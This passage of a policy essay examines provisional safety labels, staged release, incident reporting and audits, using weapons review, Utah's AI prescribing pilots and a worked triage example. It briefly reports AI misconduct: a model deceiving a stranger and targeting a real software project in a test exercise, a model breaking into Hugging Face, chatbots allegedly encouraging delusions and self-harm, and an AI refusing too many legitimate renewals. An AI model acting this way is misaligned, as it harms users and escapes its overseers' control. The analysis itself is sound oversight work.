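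In July 2020 the committee gave the Home Office a separate medical opinion on a new electric-shock weapon, the TASER 7. SACMILL's *Statement on the Medical Implications of the TASER 7* (2020) says the weapon resembles the earlier TASER X2 in many ways but has notable differences, including its laser sight and probe design. There seems to be no such report on the stronger versions of the rubber bullet.

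The arrangement has weaknesses. A defence minister appointed SACMILL's members, and the government withheld their names for security reasons, so outsiders could not check whether a member had worked for a manufacturer. The committee's statements also covered only weapons "used in accordance with published operational guidance". That is a serious limitation. The soldiers in Derry ignored the guidance on rubber bullets, and following it may not have been enough to prevent deaths, because the soldier who killed Stephen Geddis probably did follow it.

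Independent review is probably the best protection against a label that leaves out a known risk, because people who did not develop the weapon examine the evidence. It fails if they never receive that evidence. The 1982 committee had the expertise and the independence but not the injury reports. The UK's AI Security Institute is in a similar position, since Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. A reviewer with a legal right to the data would therefore be more useful than a better-qualified one who has to ask for it.

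### Utah's acne prescriptions

Staged release means expanding a product's use in steps to gather evidence. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes people's first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat children or severe acne.

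ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily, up to the 500th patient. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week. (The article's wording could also mean 500 *more* patients, which would make 600.)

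This is a sensible design, but the numbers are small. The last column assumes a serious harm that affects one patient in 200.

| Patients treated without serious harm | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm | Chance of seeing no case of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% |

Even these limits are too low for the AI alone. In the first stage a doctor can stop a dangerous prescription, so 100 unharmed patients are evidence about the AI and the doctor together. Only 400 of the first 500 patients get a prescription from the AI alone, which gives a limit of 0.75%. A doctor who reviews a decision on the same day will also miss any harm that takes weeks to appear, such as a reaction to the treatment or the worsening of a more serious condition that the AI mistook for acne.

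Once the sampling starts, evidence about individual decisions accumulates more slowly than one would expect from the number of patients. If doctors check one prescription in ten, they need a total of about 30,000 prescriptions to have a 95% chance of reviewing at least one error of a kind that occurs once in 1,000.

A limit of 0.6% is probably acceptable for mild acne, since the treatments are fairly safe and a patient can usually stop using them, but it would be alarming for a heart drug. The number of supervised cases should therefore depend on how bad the worst likely error is, and other pilots should not simply copy the figure of 500.

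### What Utah learned from refills

The state has a longer record with another company, Doctronic, whose AI has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. About 190 drugs are eligible, including treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, but that figure depends on how agreement is counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and the 97% includes every renewal that *either* doctor thought appropriate, so the second review could only raise the rate. If a second doctor had also checked the 91% and objected to one in eleven of those, both doctors would have agreed with the AI only about 83% of the time. The doctors also worked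 for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports, from data that Utah journalists obtained, that Doctronic had received 2,317 renewal requests by September and that its AI had completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reported no adverse events, but in 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. That is a rate of more than 2% if all 13 were among the completed renewals, and about 0.6% if they came from all 2,317 requests.

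Those 13 cases are far more useful than the absence of adverse events, because serious harm is rare and slow to appear, while dangerous recommendations that doctors catch are fairly common and appear at once. Whoever runs a staged release should count these near misses from the first day and state in advance how many are too many.

More cases won't reveal a problem that neither the AI nor the reviewing doctor can see. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials to show that the system can see a patient's test results, and wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The doctors in the pilot judged renewals on information the AI had gathered, so they might approve the same mistake. The 2,317 requests also average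 only about 12 per drug, and 12 renewals of one drug without harm are compatible with a harm rate as high as 22%.

The chairman of Utah's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that the board learned about the programme from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme, and the state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board was mainly worried about the later ones. The officials wrote that the AI would have to show "consistent safety" before moving on and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks,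 but they did not specify those benchmarks in the letter.

Published accounts disagree on how much review the plan requires. Nonalgorithmic reports that doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers but counts patients instead of requests. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second stage.

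To their credit, state officials have not rushed. Doctronic was still in the first stage seven months after the launch. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that outside testers had found weaknesses a malicious user might exploit, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. Few companies would publish that second admission about their own product. Without such evidence, the state could not yet compare the programme with its baseline, patients waiting for a doctor or going without their medicine.

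Doctors judged that 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning may well help patients, but it would also make the earlier results weaker evidence, just as adding propellant weakened the earlier evidence on the rubber bullet. A doctor should therefore go back to approving each renewal before the tuned system issues it.

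### Reporting incidents after release

A provisional classification is useful only if evidence of harm reaches someone who can change the classification. Two laws now require AI developers to report some of this evidence.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not. Deadlines for an initial report under the code of practice include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for these systems.

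California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports. The office must publish anonymous summaries every year from January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the system works.

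The definitions in both laws are narrow. Mythos 5 targeted a real software project during the AI Security Institute's exercise, but the institute found no resulting harm, so the event was probably not a serious incident under the EU's definition. SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but Mythos 5 deceived a stranger. Under a plausible reading, neither law required anyone to report one of the most worrying AI incidents of 2026. The institute and Anthropic published their accounts voluntarily.

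The refill pilot shows why leaving out near misses is a mistake. Airlines and aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. AI developers could report near misses more easily than most industries, since they hold the transcripts and can search hundreds of millions of them. They can also correct a fault within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

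### Outside auditors by New Year's Eve

A developer that reports its own incidents may miss some or explain them away. An auditor can check whether the developer looks for incidents. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The deadline implements voluntary commitments the companies signed at the White House in September.

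Before one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an auditor could have asked the company which models it was not monitoring. Similarly, an auditor at the Ministry of Defence might have asked in 1973 who had replied to the surgeons.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are, so until then each auditor will have to work out with the client what counts as adequate. Companies will also choose and presumably pay their own auditors, as they do for their accounts, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval before publication. These audits won't be worth much unless auditors are free to publish unfavourable conclusions, even if some of the evidence stays confidential.

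### Liability for the label

SB 53 also makes some safety labels legally risky. It forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the biggest companies. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a developer that honestly says it could not rule out a risk.

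Most harm from chatbots is far from catastrophic, so ordinary consumer protection law matters more. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

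These are allegations, and OpenAI may win. But its reply doesn't really address the point about the label. "Industry-leading" only compares ChatGPT with its competitors, so it could be true even if ChatGPT is less safe than parents were led to think. The cases may depend on what OpenAI told people and what it knew at the time, which would make the company's internal test results central to the dispute.

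A company that expects its tests to be used against it may run fewer of them, write less down, or say nothing about safety. The Ministry of Defence was prepared to pay Richard Moore almost anything to keep its test papers out of court. Courts and legislators can reduce this risk by treating an honest provisional label as a defence, as SB 53 does for reasonable statements, and by reserving the heaviest penalties for companies that never tested.

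Utah has dealt with labels by contract. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and send patients to individual arbitration, according to a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The state's later agreement with Nolla (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from using its terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also bars Nolla from implying in its advertising that the state endorses it, and specifies that the agreement itself is not an "endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI.

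The last caveat was soon dropped. Bruce put "approves" in the headline, and ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Nolla had received regulatory approval. Neither was careless, since "approves a pilot" is normal English for what Utah did, but many readers will conclude that the state has found the product safe. An important caveat therefore has to be in the few words that people will repeat.

### Cost, fatigue and self-interest

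The label costs little, even for a small developer, because it mostly records what the developer already knows. Supervised cases cost more, but not much at the scale of Utah's pilot. If a doctor spends five minutes reviewing each acne prescription, 500 reviews take about 42 hours. Following patients for months would cost far more, and it is reasonable to require that only for products that could do serious harm or that very many people use. A provisional classification also saves money if the alternative is to keep the product off the market until the evidence is complete.

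Warning fatigue is a harder problem. AI developers release new models every few weeks, so if each release got a warning triangle, every model would always have one and people would stop noticing. Because users may ignore the word "provisional", the label should come with restrictions they cannot ignore, such as a limit on what the product will do or a requirement that a doctor approve its use first. Minor updates should keep the label of the version they replace unless testing shows a difference, which would reserve the warning for changes that matter to the user.

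The objection about self-interest is the most serious, because in most of these schemes the company collects the evidence, and in AI it usually makes the classification too. People who wanted a high number could get Doctronic's 97% without lying, just by choosing among several defensible ways of counting. Fixing the method, the review date and the withdrawal trigger before the results come in removes most of that freedom. A company can still choose a trigger that is unlikely to be met, so somebody else has to approve the trigger and hold the records. Where no regulator can do that, a provisional label is still better than a confident one, but readers should treat it as the company's own opinion.

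### A worked classification

Suppose a company has built Duskline, an AI that answers a medical phone line at night. It tells each caller whether to get an ambulance, see a doctor in the morning or look after themselves. The worst likely error is telling someone with an emergency to wait. Duskline and all the figures below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Misses fewer than 1 emergency in 400 calls. *Not* shown to be as safe as the nurses it would replace. |
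| Baseline | Nurses on the same line missed 80 emergencies in 40,000 calls last year, or 1 in 500. Seven in ten pilot callers would otherwise have waited for a nurse; the others would have searched online or gone to bed. |
| Tests and their length | 1,200 live calls over eight weeks, with a nurse listening, and a check of hospital records a week after each call. A replay of 5,000 old calls. |
| Untested uses | Children under two, languages other than English, and people calling about somebody else. These calls go straight to a nurse. |
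| Bound on harm | No missed emergencies in 1,200 calls, so the rate is below about 1 in 400 with 95% confidence. |
| Classification | Provisional. A nurse reads a summary of every call within ten minutes and rings back if the advice looks wrong. |
| Review | After 10,000 calls, and no later than 1 December 2027. If nobody has completed the review by then, a nurse must listen to every call again. |
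| Withdrawal trigger | One death or permanent injury that an outside doctor attributes to the advice, or seven missed emergencies in any block of 1,000 calls. |
| Who decides | The public health authority, which also holds the call records. |

The company would like to claim that Duskline is as safe as a nurse, and it has some evidence for this. Duskline missed no emergencies in 1,200 test calls, a result that would have had only a 9% chance of happening if it missed them as often as the nurses do. But the test could not rule out a miss rate of 1 in 400, which is worse than the nurses' 1 in 500, so the claim is not on the label. Both rates come from hospital records and leave out emergencies that never reached a hospital.

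The review should allow some misses. Over 10,000 calls, the nurses would miss about 20 emergencies. If Duskline misses 12 or fewer, the authority can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than they do, ignoring the uncertainty in the nurses' rate. An AI that misses half as many emergencies as the nurses would pass this test about four times in five, but it would almost certainly fail if the authority allowed no misses.

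The withdrawal threshold of seven is also a compromise. An AI as good as the nurses would reach it in about one of every 220 blocks of 1,000 calls, so false alarms would be rare. An AI four times as dangerous would have about a 90% chance of reaching it within the first 2,000 calls. After that many calls, it would have given about 16 people bad advice, so a nurse still reads every summary.

Callers would hear a shorter version before the first question: "This is a new AI service. It can miss an emergency. A nurse will check its advice within ten minutes."

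The company will also want to update Duskline's underlying model. If every new version needed another eight weeks of supervised calls, a company that released one every six weeks would never finish testing a version before the next arrived. The authority could approve small changes after a replay of the 5,000 old calls, and require a new supervised trial when the advice changes in more than, say, one call in 100. The company would then have to choose between frequent large updates and permission to work with less supervision.
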